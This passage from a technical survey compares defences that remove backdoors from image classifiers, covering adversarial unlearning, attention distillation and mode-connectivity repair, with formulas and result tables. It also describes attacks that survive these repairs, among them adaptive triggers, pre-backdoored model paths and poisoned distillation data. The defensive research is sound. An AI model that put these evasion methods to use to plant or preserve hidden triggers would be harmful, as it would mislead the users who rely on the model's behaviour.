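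The repair therefore relies on harmful perturbations exploiting the same weakness as the trigger. This is plausible, since Wu and Wang found that perturbing a backdoored network's weights tends to make it predict the target class. But the search may also find a perturbation that would mislead any network. Training on such a perturbation lowers accuracy and may leave the backdoor intact.

### What I-BAU achieved

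Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU on a small VGG network with 20% poisoning and 5,000 clean images. On CIFAR-10, it left ASRs between 3.42% and 18.30% for seven attacks with one target class. They treat an ASR of about 10% as random guessing, so some of these backdoors were probably no longer working. However, they chose when to stop I-BAU on CIFAR-10 by matching its accuracy to that of the most effective competing defence, and a defender without the trigger could not tell which defence that was.

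I-BAU does not assume a single target class. Against an attack that shifts every class to the next one, it cut ASR from 85.02% to 10.46%, while accuracy fell from 86.38% to 80.34%. The three trigger-reconstruction methods in the comparison all failed on this attack. With 100 clean images, I-BAU cut the ASR of a Trojan backdoor to 4.00% and lowered accuracy from 84.92% to 76.9%. It took about 7 seconds on average to bring ASR below 20%.

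### Shared adversarial examples

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* that I-BAU assumes one perturbation can activate the backdoor on any image. Attacks such as WaNet and Input-Aware alter each image differently, so I-BAU offers no guarantee against them. Training on a separate perturbation for each image would cover these triggers if the search allows changes as large as the trigger's. The ASR on the clean images then can't exceed the share of those images that the network misclassifies under at least one allowed perturbation.

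That limit is loose because most harmful perturbations are unrelated to the backdoor. In one Tiny ImageNet example, adversarial training lowered accuracy significantly while the backdoor's strength fluctuated. Wei and colleagues therefore use the original backdoored model to decide which perturbations matter. Suppose the target class is "truck" and the defender perturbs a picture of a cat on which the trigger worked before the repair.

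| Original model's answer | Repaired model's answer | Could the perturbation be a working trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | Truck | Yes |
| Cat | Truck | No, because the trigger worked on the original model |
| Truck | Dog | No, because the repaired model does not choose the target class |

A trigger that still works must make both models choose the same wrong class. Wei and colleagues call such an image a shared adversarial example:

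f_old(x + ε) = f_new(x + ε) ≠ y

Here f_old is the original model, f_new is the model being repaired, and y is the correct label. The defender searches for perturbations that meet this condition, then trains f_new to classify the perturbed images correctly or at least to disagree with f_old. The analysis still includes every harmful perturbation of images on which the trigger never worked, so that the repair doesn't make those images vulnerable.

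Disagreement is enough to lower ASR, but the attacker could still cause an error, since the repaired model could classify the triggered cat as a dog. The trigger must also fall within the allowed perturbations. Wei and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because triggers are meant to be hard to see, but it is less safe for a bright patch or a pair of sunglasses.

### What each repair changes, and how they fared in later tests

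Feature Shift Tuning changes the head directly, and the extractor changes only as a result. FT-SAM can change weights in every layer, but it changes large ones most. Adversarial unlearning changes whichever weights make the network sensitive to the perturbations it finds, regardless of their layer or size.

The papers' plots suggest that triggered images also end up in different places after each method. After Feature Shift Tuning, they formed a group away from the target class, while after FT-SAM they were scattered among clean images. After I-BAU, Zeng and colleagues found them back among images of their true classes, which would be the best outcome for a user. Min and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues reported only clean accuracy and ASR in their main comparisons, so those results don't show how often triggered images returned to their true classes.

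*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), by a different group, Zhu, Wei and colleagues, compares existing defences with the group's own method, BI-BAU, on eight CIFAR-10 attacks with 5% clean data. The table gives the average ASR left after defence in this test and in the earlier comparisons.

| Test | Feature Shift Tuning | FT-SAM | I-BAU | Shared Adversarial Unlearning |
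|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues (2023), CIFAR-10, 10% poisoning | Not tested | 2.47% | 5.73% | Not tested |
| Zhu and colleagues (2023), Tiny ImageNet, 10% poisoning | Not tested | 1.16% | 60.54% | Not tested |
| Min and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 0.3% to 5% poisoning | 0.52% | 22.09% (simplified) | 21.3% | Not tested |
| Min and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet with Swin, 0.5% to 5% poisoning | 0.19% | 58.47% (simplified) | 75.0% | Not tested |
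| Zhu and colleagues (2026), CIFAR-10 | Not tested | Not tested | 33.77% | 9.96% |

The two I-BAU figures from Min and colleagues are averages of their individual results. These averages differ from the 54.46% and 70.02% printed in their tables.

Every group in the table proposed its own method, and in each of the first four rows the lowest figure is for the testing group's method. The near-zero results for Feature Shift Tuning all come from the group that proposed it. Of the four methods, I-BAU has been tested most by other groups, and it did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues suggested in 2023 that larger images make its search harder.

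I-BAU's failures do not fit the objection about triggers that vary between images. On Tiny ImageNet, it left an ASR of 95.92% for BadNets, which uses the same patch on every image, but only 1.29% for Input-Aware, whose trigger varies. In the 2026 test, it reduced WaNet's ASR to 2.80% but left 46.40% for Blended and 93.62% for SIG, which both use a fixed pattern. It also left 99.68% for Narcissus, a newer clean-label attack.

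The 2026 paper attributes the clean-label failures to overlap between clean and backdoor features, which Min and colleagues also found to be a problem at low poisoning rates. Shared Adversarial Unlearning did better, reducing the ASR of Narcissus to 10.30%, but it left SIG at 35.22% and lowered average clean accuracy by about 6 points. Even its lower ASRs may overstate the repair, because slight retraining with some poisoned images raised its average ASR across ten attacks back to 77.73%.

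## Distilling attention from a fine-tuned teacher

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Engineers first used it to compress large networks into smaller ones. Li and colleagues adapted it to remove backdoors in a method called Neural Attention Distillation, in which both networks start as copies of the backdoored model.

The defender fine-tunes one copy on the clean set and freezes it as the teacher. The defender then trains the other copy, the student, on the same clean images. The student learns both to give the correct labels and to match the teacher's attention maps, which show how strongly a layer responds at each position in the image. After training, the defender keeps only the student.

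### How the student matches the teacher

For each image, a convolutional layer produces one grid of activations per channel. If F_i is the grid of channel i, the attention map squares every activation and adds up the channels at each position:

A(F) = Σ over i of F_i²

The map has one number per position, however many channels the layer has. The table shows the calculation for an invented layer with two channels and a two-by-two grid.

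| Position | Student, channel 1 | Student, channel 2 | Student's map | Student's map, normalised | Teacher's map, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Top right | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The student's map has a norm of √(1² + 2² + 2² + 4²) = 5, and dividing each number by 5 gives the normalised map. The distillation loss for the layer is the distance between the two normalised maps:

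d = ‖ A(F_T) / ‖A(F_T)‖ − A(F_S) / ‖A(F_S)‖ ‖

where F_T stands for the teacher's activations and F_S for the student's. In the example, the maps differ by 0.6 at two positions, so d = √(0.6² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.85. To lower this loss, the student has to respond relatively less at the bottom right and more at the top left.

Normalisation removes the map's overall scale and keeps only its pattern. Doubling all the student's activations would quadruple its map but leave the normalised map unchanged. The map also doesn't record which channel responded, so it would be the same if channel 1 produced the 2 at the bottom right and channel 2 produced the 0.

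Li and colleagues used a network with three groups of layers and compared the maps after each group. The total loss, averaged over the clean images, is

L_total = L_clean + β · (d₁ + d₂ + d₃)

The weight β, chosen separately for each attack, sets how much imitating the teacher counts relative to matching the labels. Training lasts ten epochs. The learning rate starts at 0.1, which is high for fine-tuning, and falls by a factor of ten every two epochs.

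### Results against six attacks

In the original comparison, each repair method used 5% of the training data as a clean set. Five of the attacks used CIFAR-10, while Refool, which adds a faint reflection to the image, used German traffic signs. The table shows the ASR remaining after each repair, with averages and accuracy losses in the last two rows.

| Attack | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Mode-connectivity repair | Attention distillation |
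|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 17.18% | 99.73% | 4.65% | 4.77% |
| Trojan | 71.76% | 41.00% | 41.25% | 19.63% |
| Blended | 36.60% | 93.62% | 64.33% | 4.04% |
| Clean-label | 75.08% | 29.88% | 32.95% | 9.18% |
| SIG | 9.18% | 74.26% | 1.62% | 2.52% |
| Refool | 14.38% | 63.49% | 8.76% | 3.18% |
| Average ASR | 37.36% | 67.00% | 25.59% | 7.22% |
| Average loss of clean accuracy | 2.89 points | 3.00 points | 3.69 points | 2.66 points |

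Attention distillation had the lowest attack success rate on four of the six attacks and the smallest average loss of accuracy. Mode-connectivity repair, which looks for better weights along a path between two models, did slightly better on the other two attacks, BadNets and SIG.

All the models were WRN-16-1, a small network that averaged only 83.50% accuracy on clean images before any repair. Li and colleagues suspect that fine-pruning did so badly because the network is small. Its last group of layers has 64 channels, compared with 512 in the last convolutional layer that Zhu, Wei and colleagues examined for FT-SAM. With so few channels, the backdoor and the ordinary task probably share many of them, so pruning damages both.

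This explains why pruning achieved little, but not why fine-pruning did so much worse than fine-tuning on BadNets, since fine-pruning also ends with fine-tuning. Differences in training settings may be responsible, since even data augmentation had a large effect. Fine-tuning with only Cutout, which blanks out a small square in each image, left SIG with an ASR of 99.95%. The main comparison used cropping, flipping and a larger Cutout square, which left an ASR of 9.18%.

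Li and colleagues also retrained two models on images that carried the real trigger and the correct labels, which a defender normally cannot do. This left an ASR of 3.91% for BadNets, slightly lower than after distillation. It left 25.23% for the clean-label attack, compared with 9.18% after distillation.

### Why a partly cleaned teacher can be enough

After fine-tuning, the clean-label backdoor still worked on three quarters of triggered images. The teacher had been fine-tuned in much the same way, yet the student trained to imitate it had a far lower attack success rate (ASR).

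Part of the answer is that the student imitates its teacher only on clean images, which don't activate the teacher's remaining backdoor. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) distilled classifiers with ordinary backdoors into separate, smaller networks using clean images from ImageNet, a large photo collection. A BadNets backdoor had an ASR of 99.11% in the teacher and 0.11% in the student. The ASRs of Blended, WaNet and Refool also fell below 1%.

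In Neural Attention Distillation, the student starts with its own backdoor, which training has to remove. Li and colleagues argue that the student benefits both from its own training and from a teacher in which fine-tuning has already weakened the trigger's effect. They also argue that because the attention map combines all the channels, backdoor neurons receive gradients from it even when clean images don't activate them.

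The formula does not support the claim about gradients. The slope of F_i² is 2F_i, which is zero wherever channel i's activation is zero. A neuron that never responds to clean images therefore gets no more gradient from the attention loss than from the clean loss. The attention loss can still change neurons that respond weakly, even when the student already classifies the clean images well and the clean loss produces little gradient.

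Experiments with teachers that had never learned the trigger give some idea of how much the teacher's own backdoor matters. For BadNets, Li and colleagues trained five such teachers, each of a different design, from scratch on the clean set. Their students' ASRs were 2.95% to 4.68%, hardly lower than the 4.77% with a fine-tuned teacher. But these teachers classified only 61% to 65% of clean images correctly, and their students' accuracy fell to 74.53% to 79.07%, compared with 81.17% for the fine-tuned teacher's student.

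A teacher trained from scratch worked better than a fine-tuned one against Trojan, which had also resisted fine-tuning, so the backdoor left in a fine-tuned teacher may matter more against this attack. With 20% clean data, the teacher trained from scratch lowered ASR by 0.15 points more than the fine-tuned teacher, but reduced accuracy by 2.5 points. An unrepaired teacher helped little, even when the student had already been fine-tuned.

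Some of the improvement may have come from additional fine-tuning rather than from attention distillation. In another combination from the same experiments, both the teacher and the student were fine-tuned models, and ASR still fell drastically. If they were the same fine-tuned network, their attention maps matched at the start, so the attention loss was initially zero. Fine-tuning the student a second time, with the learning rate back at 0.1, may have caused much of this drop. However, repeated fine-tuning alone brought no further improvement on BadNets.

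When Li and colleagues had the student match every channel separately, the BadNets ASR was 98.44%, compared with 3.81% in the same test when it matched attention maps, which combine the channels. They point out that clean images activate backdoor neurons only weakly, and that the trigger's effect may be scattered over many channels. Matching every channel may also have kept the student closer to its original weights, because fine-tuning had probably changed the teacher's response to clean images only slightly.

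Li and colleagues also tried four versions of the attention map on BadNets, summing or averaging either plain or squared activations across channels. After five epochs, plain activations left an ASR of 6.89% when summed and 12.28% when averaged, while squared activations left 4.21% and 4.60%. They chose the sum of squared activations because it left the lowest ASR.

Averaging divides the map by the number of channels, and the normalisation cancels this out, so adding and averaging are the same method. The gap of more than five points between the two plain versions probably comes from chance variation between training runs. That gap is larger than the one between the plain and squared sums, so these results are only weak evidence that squaring helps.

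Repeating the distillation for five rounds on BadNets did not lower ASR further and sometimes raised it by about 2 points. In a single round of 20 epochs, the student overfitted to its partly cleaned teacher. Li and colleagues recommend stopping once clean accuracy on held-out images levels off, at around the fifth epoch. A defender can measure clean accuracy without the trigger.

### An adaptive attack and later tests

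An attacker who expects this repair might choose a trigger that hardly changes the attention maps. To simulate this, Li and colleagues moved the BadNets patch to the centre of the image, where most CIFAR-10 objects are. With the patch at full strength, the ASR was 90.77% after fine-tuning and 5.83% after distillation. Distillation also lowered accuracy from 83.23% to 80.41%. With fainter patches, the ASR after distillation was at most 4.92%.

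This was a fairly mild test, because the attacker only moved the patch and did not train the model to keep its attention maps normal. Li and colleagues also doubled β for the patch at full strength, although a real defender would not know which patch the attacker used.

Later work casts doubt on how much distillation adds to fine-tuning. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, repeated the comparison with the same six types of attack, the same small network and 5% clean data. The average ASR was 6.29% after fine-tuning and 5.70% after attention distillation. Fine-tuning kept slightly more accuracy and left a lower ASR on SIG.

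Their fine-tuned models started from the teacher and trained for ten more epochs, so they received about as much training as the teacher and student combined. Most of the attacks also had a poisoning rate of 20%, compared with 5% to 10% in the original comparison. Either difference could have made fine-tuning more effective, so the attention maps probably don't account for all of the original 30-point gap.

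The method did much worse on a larger network. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) reports that it left an average ASR of 29.04% over seven attacks on PreAct-ResNet18, using CIFAR-10 with 5% clean data and 10% poisoning. In the same test, Feature Shift Tuning, FT-SAM, I-BAU and Shared Adversarial Unlearning left averages between 2.09% and 6.80%.

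The average combines very different results for different attacks. Distillation left an ASR below 6% for BadNets, Input-Aware, Trojan and WaNet, but 47.64% for Blended, 70.77% for SSBA and 75.47% for LF. Wei, Liu and Zha found a similar pattern with plain fine-tuning, which worked on BadNets and Input-Aware but left SSBA and especially Blended largely intact. Distillation may therefore share the weaknesses of the fine-tuning that produces its teacher, though it seems to help with Blended.

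Other results vary just as much. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports ASRs of 7.86% to 10.43% on ResNet-18 after attention distillation, but alternative triggers still had ASRs of 63% to 85%. *BackWeak* (2025) found that attention distillation worked well against its own attack, which plants backdoors with faint triggers.

The repair does not transfer easily to other kinds of networks. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) tested it on a model that answers questions about images. The attention map combines the channels of a convolutional network, so it could not be applied directly to the part of the model that processes language, and the repair covered only the image encoder. ASR fell from 92.00% to 89.33%, while the score on ordinary questions fell by 3.28 points.

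### Changing what the student matches

Xia and colleagues kept the fine-tuned teacher but added relations between layers to the distillation loss. Their method, Attention Relation Graph Distillation, resizes the attention maps of different layers to a common size and measures the distance between each pair. The loss trains the student to match the teacher's distances as well as its maps. Another term compares each of the student's maps with all of the teacher's maps, giving more weight to the most closely related pairs.

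Adding the distances lowered the average ASR from 5.70% to 3.03%, and the further term lowered it to 2.41%. Average clean accuracy rose from 79.04% to 80.38%. The method also reduced accuracy less when the teacher was weak. When Xia and colleagues trained a teacher from scratch to repair the clean-label model, ordinary attention distillation lowered the student's accuracy from 82.43% to 64.76%, while their version lowered it to 74.02%.

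Other repairs don't use a separate teacher. *Redeem Myself* introduces SAGE, which distils attention within the backdoored network using a small number of clean images. *From Toxic to Trustworthy* also distils within the network, by aligning its shallow and deep parts, and then continues training on poisoned data. It reports a fall in ASR from 97% to 1% and an average gain of 4% in accuracy, but many defenders don't have the poisoned data.

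SAGE failed against *Megatron* (2024), a clean-label attack on vision transformers. After SAGE, the ASR still ranged from 74.30% on Tiny ImageNet to 91.15% on CIFAR-10. The paper suggests that its attack disturbs attention in layers throughout the transformer, whereas backdoors in convolutional networks mainly affect the deeper layers. If so, the transformer has no clean layers whose attention the other layers can be trained to match.

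*Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025) adapts attention distillation to graph networks, which process items and the links between them. Its attention maps show how strongly the network responds to each item, rather than to each position in an image. In the backdoored networks, attention was concentrated on the items that made up the trigger.

### Changing the teacher

For feature extractors trained without labels, *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024) compared four ways of preparing the teacher, including fine-tuning, fine-pruning and Adversarial Neuron Pruning. Fine-tuning produced the best teacher, so repairing the teacher with a more elaborate method did not necessarily help the student.

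The teacher may not need repair if the student starts from different weights. In *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022), the student learns from the suspicious model's predictions on clean, unlabeled images, which can even show things outside the model's classes. The student can't start as an exact copy of the teacher, because it would already match every prediction and training wouldn't change it.

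The choice of images is crucial. *DHBE* uses no clean images and instead trains a generator to find inputs on which the student and the backdoored teacher disagree. Training the student to agree with the teacher on all such inputs would also teach it the backdoor, so *DHBE* adds a penalty to prevent this.

Restricting distillation to clean images also doesn't guarantee a clean student. Lee and colleagues built backdoors around patterns that already occur in clean images. Students encountered these patterns during ordinary distillation, and the backdoors had ASRs of about 95% to 99% in them. *BackWeak* slightly shifts the teacher's predictions on clean images, and the student copies these shifts. Even a clean teacher doesn't protect the student if an attacker has tampered with the images. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) poisoned the distillation data with altered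 images that a clean teacher already assigned to the target class, and the student learned a backdoor from them.

A teacher can also come from outside the suspect model. *BeDKD* (2025), a distillation repair for text classifiers, describes earlier work that fine-tuned the language model BERT on a large clean dataset and used it to guide the poisoned model. This approach requires far more clean data than most repairs for image classifiers.

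Some recent repairs use the backdoored model's normal behaviour to correct its behaviour when the trigger is present. *TMT* (2026) does this for models that control robots. A frozen copy of the backdoored model chooses actions from ordinary camera views, and the student learns to choose the same actions when the trigger is in view. The robots then completed their original tasks in 92.2% to 95.5% of runs with the trigger, and success without it changed by at most 2.2%. *Sealing The Backdoor* (2025) applies the same idea to image generators and reports removing 100% of backdoors that insert a pattern of pixels and 93% of those that change the style. Both repairs train on triggered inputs, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot use them without modification.

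## Repair along a path between two models

Mode-connectivity repair mixes the weights of two networks, both of which may be backdoored, with a third set of weights that the defender trains on clean images. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* for users who have two models for the same task and trust neither. Attention distillation also uses a second network, but only as a guide that is then discarded.

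The repair builds on research from 2018. Two networks of the same design, trained separately, usually end up with very different weights, and averaging them often produces a network that classifies badly. But the loss can stay low all along a curved path between the two networks, a property called mode connectivity.

### How the defender builds the path

The weights of the two networks, w₁ and w₂, form the endpoints of the path and stay fixed. The defender adds a third set of weights θ, the bend, which determines the shape of the curve:

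φ(t) = (1 − t)² · w₁ + 2t(1 − t) · θ + t² · w₂, for t from 0 to 1

This is a quadratic Bezier curve. Each value of t gives the weights of a complete network, mixed in the following proportions.

| t | First endpoint | Bend | Second endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| 0.4 | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% |

For example, a hypothetical weight of 2.0 at the first endpoint, 0.5 at the bend and −1.0 at the second endpoint becomes 1.62 + 0.09 − 0.01 = 1.70 at t = 0.1.

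The defender chooses the bend that minimises the average clean loss over the whole path:

L(θ) = average over t of L_clean(φ(t))

At each training step, the defender draws a random t between 0 and 1, calculates the weights φ(t), runs a batch of clean images through the network with those weights, and adjusts θ to lower the loss. After training, the defender picks one value of t and deploys the network with weights φ(t).

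The network at t = 0.1 takes 81% of its weights' values from a backdoored model, so it may seem surprising that it could be free of the backdoor. But the formula can also be written as

φ(0.1) = w₁ + 0.18 · (θ − w₁) + 0.01 · (w₂ − w₁)

If the bend is far from the first endpoint, 18% of that distance can still be a large move.

### What the path did to a patch backdoor

Zhao and colleagues planted backdoors by adding a white block near the corner of 10% of the training images. In their main tests, they trained two networks on the same poisoned data and then connected them using clean images from the test set. They measured the results on 5,000 other test images.

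With a single target class, the ASR at the endpoints was between 98% and almost 100%. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG network, the ASR along the path was close to zero from about t = 0.1 to t = 0.9. In the all-targets attack, where the target depends on the image's true class, the ASR at the endpoints was 86% to 92%, and models along most of the path again resisted the trigger.

The table compares the path with fine-tuning for the single-target attack, using 2,500 clean images. Each result gives clean accuracy, then ASR.

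| Dataset and network | Point on the path | Path repair | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | t = 0.1 | 88% / 1.1% | 84% / 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | t = 0.2 | 87% / 0.6% | 85% / 0.7% |
| SVHN, VGG | t = 0.7 | 95% / 2% | 93% / 11% |
| SVHN, ResNet | t = 0.2 | 96% / 2.5% | 96% / 14% |

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning removed the backdoor about as well as the path did, but the path gave 2 to 4 points higher clean accuracy. On SVHN, the path also left a much lower ASR than fine-tuning, and for the ResNet this gap widened with fewer clean images.

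Away from the endpoints of the path, the networks misclassified triggered images at about the same rate as clean images, so they classified most triggered images correctly.

The best point on the path is hard to find without the trigger, and the points in the table range from 0.1 to 0.7. A defender can compare clean accuracy along the path, but it is usually lowest near the middle and highest near the endpoints, where the backdoor still works. A defender who picks the most accurate network could therefore pick a backdoored one.

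### Why the path might avoid the backdoor

Zhao and colleagues first tested whether any large change to the weights would have worked as well. They made 1,000 noisy copies of a backdoored network by adding random changes to its weights about as large as the differences between the two endpoints. The copies generally had low clean accuracy and a high ASR. On CIFAR-10 with VGG, noisy copies of the first endpoint averaged 21% clean accuracy and 97% ASR.

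This rules out distance alone as the explanation. But the high ASR may not mean that the backdoor survived intact, because a damaged network that assigns most images to the target class, as Wu and Wang's perturbed networks did, would produce similar figures.

The researchers also compared input gradients, which show how the loss would change if each pixel of an image changed slightly. For each image, they calculated the cosine similarity s between the input gradient of a network on the path and that of an endpoint, and converted it into a distance:

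m = |s − 1| / 2

The distance is 0 if the gradients point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite. The distance between a network on the path and the closer endpoint was smaller for clean images than for triggered ones. Zhao and colleagues infer that networks on the path still process clean images as the endpoints do, but process triggered images differently.

The argument approximates the loss around an image by its value there plus a term that depends on the input gradient. If that value is constant along the path, similar gradients imply similar behaviour. A roughly constant loss is plausible for clean images because the path is trained, but not for triggered images, because the fall in ASR means that the network's answers to them have changed. The gradients therefore confirm that behaviour along the path differs between clean and triggered images, but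 they do not explain why.

A more likely explanation is that separately trained networks may implement the same backdoor with different neurons, so mixing their weights can disrupt it. Mixing can also disrupt the ordinary task, but the defender then trains the path's bend on clean images, which restores the ordinary task and provides no training signal to restore the backdoor.

### When the defender has only one model

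Most defenders have only one suspect model. Zhao and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a copy of it on clean images and using this copy as the second endpoint. To test this, they fine-tuned the copy on 2,000 images for 100 epochs and then trained the path. When they used 250 images to train the path, the ASR had fallen to zero by t = 0.25.

The test gives little reason to use the path instead of deploying the fine-tuned copy. Like the network at t = 0.25, the fine-tuned copy no longer responded to the trigger, and it was more accurate on clean images.

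Li and colleagues, who developed Neural Attention Distillation, tried a different one-model version in their six-attack comparison. They used the same backdoored network for both endpoints. If w is that network, the formula becomes

φ(t) = [1 − 2t(1 − t)] · w + 2t(1 − t) · θ

At t = 0.3, the reported point, the weights are 58% backdoored network and 42% bend. The curve is now a straight line that runs halfway from the backdoored network to the bend and back. This version therefore amounts to training new weights to work well when averaged with the old ones.

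When Li and colleagues instead made the second endpoint a fine-tuned copy, as Zhao and colleagues had suggested, ASR rose for all six attacks, from an average of 25.59% to 31.8%. For Trojan, it rose from 41.25% to 53.31%. Average clean accuracy hardly changed.

Path repair was also slower. Li and colleagues trained the path for 100 epochs, compared with ten for the student in attention distillation, and found that it converged more slowly against BadNets. Neither of their versions used two separately trained networks, so the results don't contradict the original experiments. But they suggest that the repair loses much of its effect when the defender doesn't have two such networks, as most don't.

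### Attacks that survived the path

An attacker who expects this repair could try to supply two models that already have a backdoored path between them. Zhao and colleagues simulated this by training a path on poisoned data and adjusting its endpoints at the same time. At every point on the path, the trigger worked on more than 95% of images. The simulated attacker then released only the endpoints.

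The defender had to train a new path between the two models on clean images, and points on it from about t = 0.25 to t = 0.75 removed the backdoor. At t = 0.27, with 2,500 clean images, clean accuracy was 90% and the attack success rate (ASR) was 3.8%. The range of t that removed the backdoor was narrower than before and no longer included t = 0.1, the point used in the original CIFAR-10 test with VGG. Fine-tuning alone left an ASR of 4.1%, so the attack was not especially hard to remove by other means.

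Input-Aware backdoors were much harder to remove. Nguyen and Tran connected backdoored CIFAR-10 models and compared the error rates on clean and triggered images along the path. An error on a triggered image means the attack failed. The two rates stayed close, and the largest gap was 20 points, at t = 0.5 with 2,500 clean images. No point on the path combined good clean accuracy with a low ASR.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking*, tested the repair on networks that follow an object through a video. Their backdoor makes the tracker lose the object when the trigger appears. They trained a second backdoored tracker from a different random start, connected the two by a path and used the network at t = 0.5. They measured tracking precision, or how well the tracker locates the centre of the object.

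| Video | No repair | Path repair, 5% clean data | Path repair, 10% clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.01% | 82.00% | 84.11% |
| With the trigger | 25.52% | 17.27% | 22.05% |

The bottom row shows precision on videos with the trigger. Unlike with ASR, higher values are better for the defender, and a tracker with no backdoor scored 80.89%. The repaired trackers scored lower than the original backdoored tracker, so the attack had become slightly more effective.

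The researchers suggest, but did not test, that repairing the response to individual frames is not enough because tracking is more complex than classification. Their attack also trains the tracker to give triggered frames very different internal features from clean ones, so the repair may fall short as much because of the attack as because of the task.

### Rearranging neurons to build a better path

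Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, point out that a fine-tuned copy can be a poor second endpoint because it may remain in the same basin, or region of low loss, as the original. They connected a network containing an SSBA backdoor to a slightly fine-tuned copy and found that the backdoor loss stayed low along the curve, so the backdoor still worked throughout.

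This fits what Wei, Liu and Zha found on the straight line between backdoored and fine-tuned weights, where BadNets was the only exception. That exception helps explain why Zhao and colleagues got good results, because all their triggers were simple patches.

Peng and colleagues create a distant endpoint from the suspect model itself by changing the order of its neurons. If two neurons in a layer swap places and keep all their incoming and outgoing connections, the network's outputs do not change. In matrix form, the weights W_l of layer l become

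W_l′ = P_l · W_l · P_(l−1)ᵀ

where P_l reorders the neurons of layer l and P_(l−1)ᵀ adjusts for the new order in the previous layer. The reordered network gives exactly the same answers, including to triggered images, but its weights can be far from the original ones.

An invented network with two neurons shows why mixing the two models can disrupt a backdoor. Each neuron adds its activation to the score for one class. The trigger neuron adds 3 to the score for "truck" when the trigger is present, and the whisker neuron adds 2 to the score for "cat" when it detects whiskers.

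| Network | Clean cat | Cat with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Truck 0, cat 2 | Truck 3, cat 2 |
| Neurons swapped | Truck 0, cat 2 | Truck 3, cat 2 |
| Average of the two | Truck 1, cat 1 | Truck 2.5, cat 2.5 |

In the averaged network, both neurons respond to whiskers and to the trigger, and each raises the "cat" and "truck" scores equally. The network can therefore no longer recognise a cat, and the trigger no longer favours "truck". Training the bend on clean images can restore the link between whiskers and "cat", but restoring the link between the trigger and "truck" would not lower the loss on those images.

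### The two stages of the symmetry-based repair

The method, Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity, repeats the following steps:

1. The defender runs the clean set through the network and, in each layer, finds the reordering that makes the activations differ as much as possible from those in the original order.
2. The defender trains a curve on clean images between the network and its reordered copy, then takes the network at t = 0.4. This network has a weaker backdoor but also poor clean accuracy.
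3. The defender reorders the neurons of this new network to match those of the starting network as closely as possible.
4. The defender trains another curve between the starting network and the realigned one and again takes the network at t = 0.4, which recovers much of the accuracy.

Peng and colleagues found that one round was not enough to remove the backdoor, which is understandable because the backdoored starting network's weights still make up 36% of the final mixture. They fine-tuned the result slightly, used it to start the next round, and stopped after three rounds. The repair requires training six curves on the clean set for 200 epochs each, a total of 1,200 epochs.

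The paper also proves an upper bound on the average loss along the curve. Under its assumptions, this bound is higher when the endpoints' activations are further apart. A higher bound allows the backdoor loss to rise but does not guarantee that it will. It also allows the clean loss to rise, which is why the method needs a second stage. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

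### Results of the symmetry-based repair

Peng and colleagues gave every repair method 5% clean data and tested 16 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10. The table shows four of these combinations, all with 5% poisoning, and the averages over all 16. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR.

| Attack | No repair | Mode-connectivity repair | Symmetry-based repair |
|---|---|---|---|
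| BadNets | 92.64% / 88.74% | 92.17% / 7.62% | 89.19% / 1.90% |
| Blended | 93.66% / 99.61% | 93.23% / 99.01% | 90.14% / 10.53% |
| SSBA | 93.27% / 94.91% | 92.94% / 92.06% | 89.43% / 2.18% |
| Clean-label | 93.31% / 98.33% | 92.94% / 99.94% | 90.04% / 2.38% |
| Average of all 16 | 93.2% / 88.5% | 93.2% / 73.8% | 90.5% / 5.5% |

Ordinary mode-connectivity repair removed the BadNets backdoor but had almost no effect on the other three backdoors in the table. The repaired networks barely changed their behaviour in those three cases, so their high clean accuracy is not evidence that the repair worked. The symmetry-based version reduced the attack success rate in every case and lowered accuracy by about 3 points on average.

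The symmetry-based repair also worked against newer attacks that make the loss flatter around the backdoored weights or entangle clean and backdoor features. Against one of these, a version of BadNets called SBL, FT-SAM left an ASR of 60.03% at 5% poisoning, and the symmetry-based repair left 1.12%.

Shared Adversarial Unlearning had similar averages, with an ASR of 5.6% and a clean accuracy of 89.6%. It was less consistent, leaving an ASR of 36.16% for Blended at 1% poisoning and lowering the accuracy of one BadNets model to 65.38%. But on the other 15 models, it was slightly more accurate than the symmetry-based repair.

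On ImageNet100, a collection of larger photographs in 100 classes, the symmetry-based repair left an average ASR of 4.2%, while ordinary mode-connectivity repair left 83.3%, slightly more than before the repair. But the loss of accuracy was greater on this dataset. Of the 16 backdoored networks, 14 started with about 84% clean accuracy, and the symmetry-based repair lowered their average by 5.7 points. The other two started at about 73% and improved.

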